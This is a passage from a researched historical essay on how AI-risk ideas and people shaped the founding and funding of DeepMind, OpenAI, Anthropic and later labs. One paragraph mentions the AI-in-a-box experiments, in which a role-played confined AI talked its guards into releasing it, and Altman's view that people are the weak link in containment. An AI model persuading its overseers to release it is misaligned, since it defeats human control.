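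It is harder to know how far Yudkowsky influenced Thiel's opinion of AI. Thiel had been giving money to Yudkowsky's institute, which could mean that Yudkowsky had persuaded him that AGI was coming, or that he already thought so and went looking for people who agreed. The reasons Mallaby gives for the investment are ordinary ones for a venture capitalist and don't depend on a fear of AI. According to the *Book review* on LessWrong, Thiel was comfortable with DeepMind partly because hardly anyone else would have backed it. Shortform (2026), summarising a podcast interview with Mallaby, adds that Luke Nosek, a partner at Thiel's firm Founders Fund, championed the deal, and that Thiel encouraged his partners to make bets of this kind.

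By 2010 Yudkowsky was warning that AGI could go badly wrong, so the introduction, unlike the talk, belongs to the period of AI risk writing. But he helped by knowing Thiel, and the investment didn't require anyone to read or believe a warning. A conference devoted only to AI's promise would presumably have worked just as well with the same guests.

### Were there other investors?

Thiel's money matters most if nobody else would have provided it, and Mallaby thinks nobody would have. He told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that there was "no plan B" and that nobody else was crazy enough to invest in an AI company whose first product was clearly more than a decade away.

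The price supports him. Mallaby says Thiel invested $2 million for half the company, a sum Mallaby calls derisively small. Hagey gives $2.25 million and The Last Invention gives $2.5 million, but the differences hardly matter. On Mallaby's figures, DeepMind was worth about $4 million, and Google paid $658 million for it at the beginning of 2014. Founders with a second offer would surely have held out for more. I trust the price more than the recollections because the founders agreed to it at the time, when they had no reason to make their story more dramatic. But three people with no product would have struggled to get good terms from anyone, so the price is better evidence of a weak bargaining position than of a lack of other interested investors.

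In Mallaby's best story about the difficulty of raising money, a London venture capitalist took Hassabis to lunch, gave him far too much to drink and offered him a job as a currency trader. This was in the late 1990s, when Hassabis was raising money for Elixir, not DeepMind. London may have been nearly as hard to raise money in by 2010, and millicosm takes Mallaby to think so, but the story doesn't show that. A list of the investors who turned DeepMind down in 2010 would be much better evidence.

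Raising money stayed hard after the first round. Hassabis was spending about half his time looking for funds in California, which he hated. Mallaby recalls Thiel's partners asking where the product was, and Hassabis replying, in effect, that you don't ask that about the biggest invention in human history. By late 2012 Thiel had stopped investing. The *Book review* attributes this to the cost and to his view that AI had become too mainstream. The reviewer finds the second reason bizarre for 2012, but it makes more sense given the auction for Hinton and his students that year.

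According to Mallaby, Hassabis and Elon Musk met because Thiel had funded them both, and that meeting led to Musk's later investment in DeepMind. So Yudkowsky's introduction also contributed indirectly to Musk's investment.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a prominent donor to work on AI risk, is often listed with Thiel as a funder of DeepMind. Tallinn has called that description moderately misleading. He took no part in the first round, but his investment fund joined the second and third and ended up with about 1% of the company, which would have been worth some $6.6 million at the price Google paid. Tallinn is the investor whose concern about AI is least in doubt, so a reader who believes he was there at the start will think that such concern motivated DeepMind's first funding. His money could still have been important, since even a small investment can keep a company going between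 larger ones, but there is no sign that DeepMind would have failed without it.

Without the Summit and Thiel, the founders might have found another investor within a few months. Or they might have returned to their research posts and tried again after the Hinton auction, or gone to work for Google, which by then was hiring people like them. I think a delay or a move to Google is more plausible, given the price. If so, Thiel's money gave DeepMind a head start of about two years and a period of independence. That makes the case for the funding route considerably stronger than the case for inspiration, but it only concerns whether DeepMind existed in 2010, and leaves open whether AI as a whole moved any faster.

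### Safety in the first plans

Patel told Legg that Legg's own blog posts from around the time of DeepMind's founding gave accelerating safety as the motive. Legg neither accepted nor disputed this. He said that he had worried about AGI safety since well before DeepMind, and that the company had always had a safety group. He also said that its first safety hire, in about 2013, had already published on the subject but would work on safety only part-time, for fear that giving up capabilities work would damage his career.

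These statements are consistent only if the safety group was, for the first three years or so, Legg and whoever else was interested. Legg wanted to hire people for safety work but couldn't, because the field was even less respectable than AGI. Meanwhile the company was hiring people to train neural networks to play Atari games. I don't read this as evidence that Legg was insincere, because he had written about the danger when he had nothing to gain from it. But it does suggest that a founder's worries may have little effect on a company's early work.

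Hassabis had a different idea of safety. In the passage quoted in the *Book review*, Mallaby writes that Hassabis shared the Singularity crowd's assumption that the best hope for safe AI was a "singleton", here meaning a single project with no serious rival. He imagined elite scientists working together on superintelligence at a secluded research centre. He liked to point out that DeepMind's first London office was near the crossing where the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, and Mallaby says Hassabis saw the company as the new Manhattan Project.

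This is the careful-builder argument with the added condition that the other capable builders join in. It could have reached Hassabis through Legg. If it did, the literature on AI risk had more influence on how he hoped to control AGI than on his decision to build it, since he had wanted to build it for years. But the argument may also have made that ambition easier to live with, because someone who believes that one responsible team should build AGI, and who is assembling a team, can pursue AGI without dismissing his fears about it.

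The plan depended on other people agreeing to it. When Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google, he negotiated for an oversight committee to keep its technology safe. He invited Musk, whose own bid for the company had failed, to join. The committee met at SpaceX in 2015. Musk helped found OpenAI as a rival the same year, and the committee no longer exists.

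## OpenAI's founding: what documents of the time show

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024 for betraying its charitable purpose, and a jury in California began hearing the case in April 2026. The trial gave him and Altman a chance to explain again why they had started the company, but it also brought out emails they wrote in 2015, which are better evidence of their reasons. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects many of these emails, and Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* describes others that became exhibits. Altman had also written about AI on his blog before OpenAI existed, when he ran the startup investor Y Combinator and had no AI company to defend.

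The emails are a biased selection, because each side published what suited it. For example, OpenAI quotes one from November 2015 in which Musk thought an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better, but in another email that month he proposed an independent charity. The lawsuit was also about control, money and broken promises, so the lawyers had little reason to look for emails about what the founders had been reading.

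### Altman's blog

Altman was interested in AGI before he was afraid of it. In *AI*, a blog post that Hagey's biography dates to February 2014, he picked AI as the technology trend people were probably ignoring. He thought that AGI might work, and that if it did it would be "the biggest development in technology ever". He wrote that a few private or recently acquired companies were making impressive progress in secret, and may well have had DeepMind in mind, since Google had just bought it. He wondered whether people would want to build conscious machines, and hoped that computers would get very good at doing things while people got very good at thinking, but he didn't mention any danger to humanity.

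A year later, Altman listed experts who had dismissed flight, nuclear energy and other inventions in *Technology predictions*, ending with the "many otherwise smart people" who in 2015 found superhuman machine intelligence ridiculous. At about the same time, he wrote in two posts called *Machine intelligence* that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". It would not need to hate people, he argued, because most goals could make use of resources that people are using, just as we wash our hands without wishing the bacteria any harm. He recommended *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had seen on the topic.

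Altman didn't name Yudkowsky, but Yudkowsky's influence is easy to find in the second post. Altman suggested that developers might have to work on computers cut off from all networks, but doubted that this would stop anything except accidents. He wrote that people would always be the weak link, and referred readers to "the AI-in-a-box thought experiments". Yudkowsky made these famous by playing a confined AI in text conversations and persuading some of the people playing its guard to let him out. Altman also thanked Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute, for reading drafts of both posts. The other readers he thanked included Holden Karnofsky, a prominent effective altruist, and "especially" Dario Amodei.

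These acknowledgements are the best evidence from the time for Altman's later claim about Yudkowsky. They show that Altman was in touch with Yudkowsky's institute a few months before he proposed OpenAI, but not that anyone there convinced him, since a person who sends out a draft has usually made up his mind already. Altman could also have learned about the box experiments from Bostrom's book.

*Superintelligence* came out between the first post and the later ones, and is the most likely reason for the change. But Altman was also hearing about AI from other people. He had talked about DeepMind with Thiel, its first investor, who could have told him that serious people were trying to build AGI and making progress.

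In an interview ten years later, Altman gave more weight to his ambition. *Sam Altman says he 'stalked' his OpenAI cofounder* (Dyos, 2025) quotes him as recalling that people were afraid to talk to him in 2014 because he was saying he "wanted to start an AGI effort". If he remembered the year correctly, he may have wanted to build AGI before he thought it dangerous. The date is somewhat doubtful, because when he wrote about AI at length in early 2015, he asked for regulation and safety research but did not suggest that anyone start a new lab.

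### Musk's fears

Musk's interest in AI began with its dangers. By the time he read *Superintelligence*, Hassabis had told him over lunch that a rogue AI could follow humanity to Mars, and Musk had invested in DeepMind. In August 2014 he recommended the book on Twitter and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. That October he told an audience at MIT that developing AI was like summoning a demon. The book probably strengthened a fear he already had, and the first well-documented warning he received came from Hassabis, who was building AGI.

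Musk told the jury that he had worried about AI's potential for years, according to KEYT, and techyes (2026) dates the worry to his childhood. That may be true, but the lawsuit gave him a reason to stress it, because his case depended on his having funded OpenAI for humanity's sake.

Musk also gave the jury a much simpler explanation. He said he had asked Larry Page, Google's co-founder, what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. Page said that this would be fine as long as the AI survived, and called Musk a "speciesist" for objecting. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Musk testified that OpenAI exists because of that insult. Page's side is missing, and accounts disagree about the date. Metz and colleagues put the argument at Musk's birthday party in July 2015, while Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk puts it in 2013. If the later date is right,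 Musk had already agreed to Altman's plan when Page insulted him.

Musk also told the court that he came up with the idea for OpenAI, The Decoder reports. The emails suggest that the idea was Altman's. On 25 May 2015 Altman asked Musk whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", and Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation. The two men may have discussed it before, since Fortune (2026) reports that they spent weeks talking over their fears about AI, but Musk's reply doesn't read as if the idea had been his.

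Musk's fear still seems to have been real. In November 2015 he told Altman that he would give the lab whatever time was useful, even if that took time away from Tesla and SpaceX. If he really believed that AI might be the biggest near-term threat to humanity's existence, he wrote, "then action should follow belief". He was writing privately to someone who had already asked for his help and whom he didn't need to impress. He was less reliable about money. That month he promised to cover whatever part of a $1 billion commitment other donors didn't provide, but by his own testimony he gave $38 million.

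### The Puerto Rico conference

In January 2015 the physicist Max Tegmark and his Future of Life Institute held a three-day meeting in Puerto Rico, with no reporters present, for people who wanted to build AGI and people who feared it. According to The Last Invention's *The Scouts* (2025), the guests included Hassabis, Musk, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Ilya Sutskever, a Google researcher who had been one of Hinton's two graduate students on the 2012 image-recognition paper. Bostrom recalls that the two groups had previously had little contact. Tegmark recalls that people who had thought each other crazy became more reasonable over lunch and wine.

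The conference is a doubtful starting point for OpenAI. Musk and Sutskever, who helped found the company eleven months later, were both there, but Altman, who proposed it, was not. And at the end of the conference, four months before Altman wrote to him, Musk responded to the danger by promising $10 million for research on making AI safe. His promise shows that someone who accepts the warnings can fund safety work instead of starting a lab. Musk seems to have moved from one to the other because of what he thought Google would do.

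Tegmark also recalls an understanding that the people present would try to avoid a race. The text he quotes, that teams developing AI "should actively cooperate to avoid corner cutting on safety standards", is from the Asilomar AI Principles, which came out of a second conference in January 2017. Altman signed the principles. A month earlier, Musk had complained to colleagues at another of his companies that DeepMind was moving very fast, and that making OpenAI a nonprofit might have been a mistake because its "sense of urgency" was lower.

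### From "AI is dangerous" to "we should build it"

Altman's email of 25 May 2015 comes closest to a founding argument. He had concluded that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He thought that many of the top fifty researchers could be recruited, and that some kind of nonprofit could make the technology belong to the world.

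Altman's email to Musk makes the careful-builder argument but leaves out the danger, presumably because Altman had already written about it and Musk needed no persuading. In blog posts a few months earlier, Altman had instead asked governments to regulate superhuman AI. He still promised in the email to support regulation, but he gave Musk no reason to think that AI couldn't be stopped, and the rest of the argument depends on that claim. The claim was also convenient for Altman, who had been excited about AGI since at least early 2014.

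Altman's June 2015 plan relied on rules to make the lab safer than Google. Five people would govern it: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who funds much of effective altruism. A foundation would own the technology, and safety would be "a first-class requirement". In October Altman proposed a safety board that would act as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous, and in November he wanted bylaws requiring the board's consent. These precautions were serious on paper, but they mostly governed what the lab would release, and none would have made it build more slowly.

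Altman also had a public letter on regulation ready, and suggested holding it until the lab was under way, when he expected more people to support it. He may have been right, but this meant starting a new competitor before calling for restraint.

Whether a careful new AI lab makes the world safer depends partly on how much it speeds everyone up. In the collected emails from 2015, nobody asks whether a new lab would speed Google up. OpenAI's founders knew Google's DeepMind would react, because on launch day Altman passed on a rumour that it was about to make "massive counteroffers" to OpenAI's staff. Two months later Musk wanted to give OpenAI "a high sense of urgency", and told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

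The founders said they most feared one company or person controlling AGI. Musk's first suggestion for a name was Freemind, to contrast with what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". Bostrom's main worry was instead that a superintelligence might have the wrong goals, in which case it matters much less who owns it. The founders seem to have taken their sense of the stakes from the literature on AI risk and added their own remedy, which was to spread AI widely.

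### Brockman and Sutskever

Greg Brockman came to OpenAI from the payments company Stripe, where he had taken part in a LessWrong reading group. He had therefore encountered the arguments about AI risk before he joined, but his emails begin in November 2015, too late to show whether those arguments drew him in. He told Musk that he wanted to shift the conversation towards "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company", adding that this was the best way to become a leading research institution. In March 2016 he said that many AI agents of similar ability could keep any one bad actor in check. What he wrote clearly shows a fear of concentrated power, but an interest in AGI could easily have come first.

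Sutskever's interest in building AI almost certainly came before his worry about its risks, since he was building neural networks years before there is any record of him worrying about them. He had attended the 2015 Puerto Rico conference on AI safety, and by January 2016 he was discussing the risk of a sudden jump in AI ability as a familiar idea. In July 2017 he told Musk that being in the business of "building safe AGI" required the best AI results every year, more than eight times as many graphics processors and, eventually, large amounts of capital. The money would give them a chance of "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". A lab that wants to be both first and careful has to do a great deal of capabilities work, however worried its founders are. In May 2026 Altman cited the same need for money to defend OpenAI's move to a for-profit structure, according to Axios'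 *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

By September 2017 the founders were applying the argument to one another. Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and that he was negotiating for a structure that would let him become the dictator. They asked Altman, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They still couldn't tell after working with him for nearly two years, which is a good reason not to infer his motives too confidently from a few emails.

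The warnings may have mattered less to the first employees. Musk wrote that the whole point of the launch announcement was "to attract top talent". In their drafts of its opening, he and Altman both promised to benefit humanity and spread the technology widely, and neither mentioned any danger to humanity. The appeal seems to have worked, because OpenAI initially offered its founding staff $175,000 a year plus a stake in Y Combinator's startups, while one of them had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million from Facebook's AI lab.

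### An objection from the rationalists

Six days after the launch, Scott Alexander, one of the best-known rationalist bloggers, attacked the plan in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He imagined a world in which anyone could build a nuclear weapon cheaply and a mistake usually destroyed half the planet. The elites sent instructions to every household to stop any one country from monopolising the weapon, and everyone was dead within a week. The Future of Life Institute, which Musk had promised $10 million for safety research, republished the post.

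In January 2016, somebody emailed Musk Scott Alexander's essay "Should AI Be Open?", warning that OpenAI's approach might increase the risk to the world. Musk forwarded the email to the other founders. Sutskever accepted much of the essay's argument, replying that if AI could improve suddenly and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous. He said OpenAI should therefore become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing its science was the right strategy for now, partly "for recruitment purposes". Musk agreed, answering "Yup".

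Within a month of OpenAI's launch, two of the founders had privately agreed that openness was temporary. After reading a strong objection from the community most worried about AI, they changed their view of what to publish, but neither addressed whether they should be building AGI.

### Yudkowsky's verdict

Yudkowsky thought the launch was a disaster. Markowitz writes in *Will AI save us or destroy us?* that Yudkowsky has said that on that day he "realized that humanity probably wasn't going to survive". In 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that the launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival", and that nothing else its participants had done in their lives mattered by comparison. He complained that a spirit of cooperation had begun to form among AI researchers, and that Musk had wrecked it by making the question who would own the technology.

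Tegmark's memories of Puerto Rico suggest that the goodwill was real. It may not have lasted anyway, since Google already owned DeepMind, Facebook had its own lab, and neither had agreed to slow down. But if the goodwill was fragile, it was also easier to break, and before the end of the year two of the conference's guests had started a rival to a third guest's lab.

### Was Yudkowsky "critical"?

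By the time Altman said in 2023 that Yudkowsky had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI, Yudkowsky had been publicly attacking the whole enterprise for some time. TIME reports that in April 2022 he announced that his institute's new mission was "Death With Dignity" and put humanity's chance of survival at 0%. Altman had a reason to exaggerate, because crediting such a critic with OpenAI's founding also makes him partly responsible for it.

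The documents support the weaker claim that Yudkowsky's ideas, mostly through Bostrom and perhaps through Muehlhauser, helped shape the view of AI that Altman held a few months before he wrote to Musk. Nobody mentions Yudkowsky in the collected emails from 2015. This is weaker evidence because the lawyers weren't looking for his name, but his absence is still surprising if he played a critical role directly.

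It is harder to argue that OpenAI would not have existed without Yudkowsky's writing. Bostrom was writing about superintelligence in the 1990s, before Yudkowsky founded his institute, and might have written a book like *Superintelligence* without him. Altman was excited about AGI before he showed any fear of it. Hassabis had alarmed Musk, and both Musk and Altman were worried about Google.

Yudkowsky may have mattered more through DeepMind. He introduced its founders to Thiel, whose backing led to Hassabis meeting Musk. If DeepMind had failed for lack of money in 2010, Musk might never have met Hassabis, and Google would have had no DeepMind for him and Altman to compete with. Altman could then be right that Yudkowsky was critical, but the reason would be an introduction at a conference rather than anything he wrote about the dangers of AI.

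## Anthropic and later ventures started by people worried about AI

The group that left OpenAI to found Anthropic had led much of OpenAI's safety research, and several had long-standing ties to effective altruism or to Yudkowsky's institute. They had clearly heard the warnings about AI risk, but it is less clear whether the warnings brought them into the field, and whether their work there was on safety or capabilities.

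### How the founders came to AI

Of the founders of frontier labs, Benjamin Mann comes closest to saying that a warning drew him into building AI. In the podcast interview *Anthropic’s Benjamin Mann* (2025), he said that years of reading science fiction had made thinking machines easy to imagine, but that the danger "became real" when he read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in about 2016. He was struck by how hard it would be to make an AI system understand human values at all. He "immediately decided" that he had to join OpenAI, then a tiny lab that he had heard of only because a friend knew Greg Brockman.

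Mann went to work at OpenAI because he had read the best-known book on AI risk, and he did capabilities work there. He was one of the first authors on the GPT-3 paper, gave demonstrations that helped raise a billion dollars from Microsoft, and moved the model onto Microsoft's systems so that customers could use it.

Mann was recalling a decision from nine years earlier, and he now helps run a company that recruits people by telling them its mission matters. His "immediately" may also be imprecise, since he gave no date for joining OpenAI and had spent a couple of months working at MIRI. But he had no obvious reason to invent the role of Bostrom's book, and his time at MIRI suggests he was looking for a way to reduce the danger. OpenAI was then presenting itself as the lab that would build AGI for everyone's benefit, so a frightened programmer could easily have thought it was the right place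 to help. Without the book, Mann might still have ended up in AI, as many good programmers did in those years, though perhaps not at OpenAI and not so early.

Dario Amodei took a different route into AI. *The making of Dario Amodei*, a profile in the newsletter Big Technology based on interviews with him and many of his friends and colleagues, traces his career to his father's death from a rare illness in 2006. The illness then killed half its patients, but within four years a new treatment allowed doctors to cure 95% of cases. Amodei moved from theoretical physics to biology, studied the retina at Princeton and then proteins around tumours at Stanford, and decided that the problems were too complex for people to solve unaided. He thought AI was the only technology that could "bring us beyond human scale". In November 2014 he joined Baidu's AI laboratory.

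In that account, Amodei wanted cures sooner. His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, remembers an even earlier influence, Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, which he read in college. Kurzweil was enthusiastic about AI, so if a book drew Amodei towards it, the book was probably a hopeful one. Kurzweil also persuaded Shane Legg of DeepMind to expect AGI within a few decades.

Big Technology dates Amodei's interest in safety to his time at Google, where he worked for ten months after Baidu and co-wrote a paper on how AI systems might misbehave. It may have started sooner, since Altman thanked him "especially" for reading drafts of his two posts on the dangers of superhuman AI in early 2015, when Amodei was still at Baidu. But Altman may simply have wanted a machine learning expert to check them. When Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016 to work on safety, he already believed that bigger models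 trained on more data got steadily better. He had learned this from Baidu's work on speech recognition rather than from Bostrom.

### The ties to effective altruism

Amodei was connected with effective altruism before he worked in AI. His sister has said he was a fan, in about 2007 or 2008, of GiveWell, which evaluates charities. He was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to give at least 10% of one's income to effective charities. People around GiveWell were mostly concerned with global poverty in those years, so neither fact shows that anyone had warned him about AI.

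Dario Amodei shared a house with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, while he and Christiano were advising Karnofsky's foundation, Open Philanthropy, on technical matters. The foundation gave OpenAI $30 million on Karnofsky's recommendation. Karnofsky married Daniela Amodei. Fortune (2025) reported that he had joined Anthropic that January to help develop its safety strategy.

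According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, Jack Clark, another founder, and Amanda Askell, an early employee, also signed the pledge, and Mann wrote a 2019 blog post called "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist". Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for one effective altruism conference in San Francisco, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Three of them were recruiters, so Anthropic evidently still expects to find staff there.

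Daniela Amodei has played down the connection to effective altruism, telling Wired that she was no expert on it, didn't identify with the term and thought it a bit outdated. Her claim not to be an expert is hard to take at face value given her husband's career. Companies have had a reason to distance themselves from the movement since the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in fraud in November 2022, because its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the movement's most prominent donors. Anthropic's present-day statements are therefore poor evidence of how close its founders were to the movement in 2016 or 2020.

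### Why they left OpenAI

Mann said that Altman used to describe OpenAI as three tribes, for safety, research and startups, that had to keep each other in check. Mann found this odd because the company's whole mission was supposed to be safe AGI, and he felt that "when push came to shove" safety wasn't the top priority. Dario Amodei puts more weight on character, and told Big Technology that if a company's leaders aren't trustworthy, "you're just contributing to something bad." Clark recalled spending half his time trying to convince colleagues of his group's views and the other half working.

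In an interview with Fortune (2023), Amodei said the people who left OpenAI believed that models would keep improving as developers put more computing power into them, and that scale alone wouldn't give a model good values, so somebody had to work on that separately. The first belief gave them a reason to hurry. The journalist Karen Hao, in her history of the company, quotes one of them as saying that each new generation of models would cost more to train, so "we're on a clock". On this account, the founders saw that they had limited time to start a competitor, which is an ordinary commercial worry as well as a safety one. Hao thinks the split was also about who would have power over AI.

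### The first investors

Anthropic (2021) announced its first large funding round, of $124 million, in May of that year. Jaan Tallinn led it, and the other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, James McClave and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Tallinn and Moskovitz were two of the largest funders of work on AI risk. People who thought AI might kill everyone invested much more in Anthropic than the $2 million or so that DeepMind first raised from a venture capitalist who liked long shots.

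Schmidt was an exception. He told Big Technology that an investor at that stage has essentially no data and must bet on the person, and that he expected Anthropic to be "a very interesting research lab".

Writers often list Bankman-Fried among the people who got Anthropic started. Tallinn has corrected this, pointing out that FTX took no part in the initial round and bought $500 million of non-voting shares later, when the company was already well under way. The funding announcements are consistent with his account. The 2021 announcement doesn't name Bankman-Fried, while SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022) reports that he led the second round in April 2022, joined by his FTX colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh. If the reported $500 million is right, FTX provided about 70% of the $704 million that Anthropic raised in the two rounds. It therefore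 funded much of Anthropic's early growth but played no part in its founding. Amodei told Big Technology that Bankman-Fried was keen on AI and interested in safety, but had enough red flags that Anthropic kept him off its board.

These two rounds are the clearest example at any lab of concern about AI risk leading people to fund a company that trains frontier models. The company may not have needed their money, since Tallinn himself thinks ordinary venture capitalists would have invested. The investors could tell that the company planned to work on capabilities, because Amodei said in the 2021 announcement that the goal was research that would "let us build more capable, general, and reliable AI systems".

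### "Moderate accelerationists"

In September 2025 Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of AI Safety Camp, a programme that helps people start safety research, published a long critique of Anthropic's founders. He argued that from the beginning they had acted as "moderate accelerationists", speeding up AI while giving flawed reasons for thinking this made it safer. He said that he had presented only the case against them.

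This account starts at OpenAI and relies heavily on Hao's book. Amodei co-led the work on GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), partly for safety reasons. He told Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model strong enough for people to have "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences" with it. An enlarged version of GPT-2 then helped win over Bill Gates, the holdout at Microsoft against investing in OpenAI.

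Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips in a new supercomputer that Microsoft was supplying, at a time when researchers considered a few dozen a lot. Some colleagues wanted to scale up more gradually. According to Hao, Amodei argued that OpenAI should build the larger model as fast as possible but hold off on releasing it, to gain time to make it safe before anyone else caught up. This is the careful-builder argument applied to a single model. But Amodei didn't control the release, and OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020.

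In January 2020 several future founders of Anthropic wrote a paper on scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's performance and its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. The paper contained no secret technique, but anyone with money could use it to estimate roughly how much improvement the money would buy. Ellen also asks why they published it if they wanted gradual development. The best answer is probably that they were scientists who had found something remarkable, which supports his view that they were behaving as capabilities researchers.

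He also includes the research on learning from human feedback. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and others showed that an AI system could learn a task from people's judgements about which of two short clips of its behaviour was better, with people judging less than 1% of what it did. Researchers later used the method to make language models follow instructions and avoid offensive answers. Ellen argues that this made the models fit to sell without solving the deeper problem of controlling a superintelligence. Both claims may be true, but blaming safety researchers because their work was useful is harsh, since the same standard would fault any safety research that works on existing systems.

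Finally, Ellen turns to competition. In 2023 a leaked investor pitch showed that Anthropic planned to spend a billion dollars over eighteen months on a model ten times more capable than the best then available. That July it offered a model that could read about 75,000 words at once, far more than ChatGPT could, and in October 2024 it released a system that could operate a computer. Ellen concedes that none of these was a major advance on the state of the art and that Anthropic has been less reckless than OpenAI, but he doesn't think being less reckless is good enough.

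The case is weakest on how much of the speed-up this group caused. Ellen guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. He has some evidence, since Google's leaders didn't commit to very large language models until ChatGPT frightened them. But that is an argument about OpenAI as a whole, not this group. Within the company, Ilya Sutskever wanted to test how far such models would scale, Brockman wanted to raise OpenAI's profile, and Altman wanted to make the most ambitious attempt possible. Ellen himself notes that Sutskever was officially in charge of the scaling work. If Amodei had refused to build GPT-3, his colleagues would probably have built something like it, perhaps later and smaller.

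One reader objected that the title was misleading, because "accelerationist" suggests wanting faster AI for its own sake. Ellen replied that he was describing how the researchers acted, and agreed that they "obviously had safety concerns and tried to delay releases". Their disagreement reflects a real difficulty, since the human-feedback research is safety work if judged by its purpose but may be capabilities work, like GPT-3, if judged by its effects. Anthropic does a lot of both kinds of work by either standard. Its research into the inner workings of models is safety work. Training each new version of Claude, its main model, is much more expensive and is capabilities work, even though Anthropic's founders regard it as necessary for the safety research.

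### The argument for being at the frontier

Anthropic argued in March 2023 that the most serious dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. It reasoned that if cautious people refused to build such models, they would be studying obsolete systems while somebody else built the dangerous ones. Mann gave an example from OpenAI, where his colleagues had tried to have AI systems debate each other so that a person could judge which was right. They got basically no results because the models weren't good enough, but he says the same technique now works.

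The example shows that one safety idea had to wait for more capable models. But it doesn't show that safety researchers had to train those models themselves, since they could have worked on another company's models if that company had given them access.

The argument also depends on a company staying near the frontier without pushing it forward, which has proved hard. Anthropic said in the same statement that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for research instead of releasing it. Moskovitz believed that Anthropic had a policy of not advancing the frontier, and the writer Gwern Branwen got the same impression from a conversation with Amodei in October 2022. Anthropic employees have since said that this was roughly what the company was doing at the time, but never a commitment. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it presented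 as an advance on every rival model.

The need for money explains much of the change. Mann recalls that he had to convince "the whole company" that it needed a product, so the founders apparently didn't set out to sell one. He now works on products himself, and said in *Anthropic’s Benjamin Mann* that without them Anthropic wouldn't have the revenue to pay for safety research or the influence to affect policy. This need for revenue also means that a lab founded for safety research has to keep winning customers from OpenAI and Google, and customers mostly pay for capability.

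Amodei also argues that good conduct spreads through a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts a precaution and rivals copy it so as not to look worse. The best evidence for this is that after Anthropic published a responsible scaling policy in September 2023, tying stronger safeguards to more capable models, OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published policies of their own. But the British government had also asked companies for such policies before its AI summit that autumn, so Anthropic's example can't be the only reason they did so.

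Readers of Ellen's essay on LessWrong defended Anthropic in several ways. An employee who joined in 2021 wrote that many of the essay's factual claims were wrong, that Hao was not a reliable source on the company, and that he would have quit years before if he had thought otherwise. He had written down in advance some of the things that would make him leave. This is better than a bare assurance because he can check himself against the list, but he was relying partly on information that he couldn't share and that outsiders therefore can't weigh.

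Another reader argued more generally that if everyone who worries about AI refuses to work on capabilities, the first and larger effect will be that people who don't worry build it, with any slowdown coming second. In terms of the earlier calculation, this reader thinks the difference in care between the newcomer and its rivals is large and the haste it adds is small, while Ellen thinks the reverse. Neither offers a measurement. The reader's argument is stronger for a senior researcher who can influence a lab than for someone founding a new one, because a new lab adds a competitor as well as some careful employees.

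Ellen's side gained evidence in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its responsible scaling policy. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The employee had listed a severe or wilful violation of the policy among the reasons he would quit, and another commenter asked him why the rewrite didn't count as such a violation.

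One argument for the new rule is that if a company level with its rivals stops, the rivals carry on and the race loses its most careful competitor. Bostrom's point about a country with a lead in military technology also suggests that the leader is the one in a position to slow down. But if every lab adopts the rule and the labs are close together, none of them ever pauses, however dangerous the models become, and each can truthfully say that it would have stopped if it had been further ahead. A founder in 2021 could have argued that Anthropic would behave differently from an ordinary competitor when it mattered most. Since the rule was rewritten, that argument applies only when Anthropic is ahead.

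### Safe Superintelligence, Mechanize and a hedge fund

Three later ventures are often added to the list, and their links to the literature on AI risk are very different.

Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross, an investor, and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI researcher. He had spent his last year at OpenAI helping to lead a team working on how to control superintelligent systems, and had voted to remove Altman before changing his mind. The company announced that it would have one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence, so that commercial pressure couldn't distract it. Sutskever's worries about risk probably explain the company's name and its refusal to sell anything sooner, but his earlier career suggests that he would have kept building AI without those worries. Investors didn't have to share his concerns, and the first billion dollars came partly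 from the firm of Marc Andreessen, who thinks that people will die if AI is slowed down.

Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett started Mechanize in April 2025 after working at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI and has received much of its funding from Open Philanthropy. Mechanize makes simulated workplaces and tasks for training AI systems, and its stated aim is to fully automate the economy. This is capabilities work, and it angered people who had supported Epoch in order to make AI safer.

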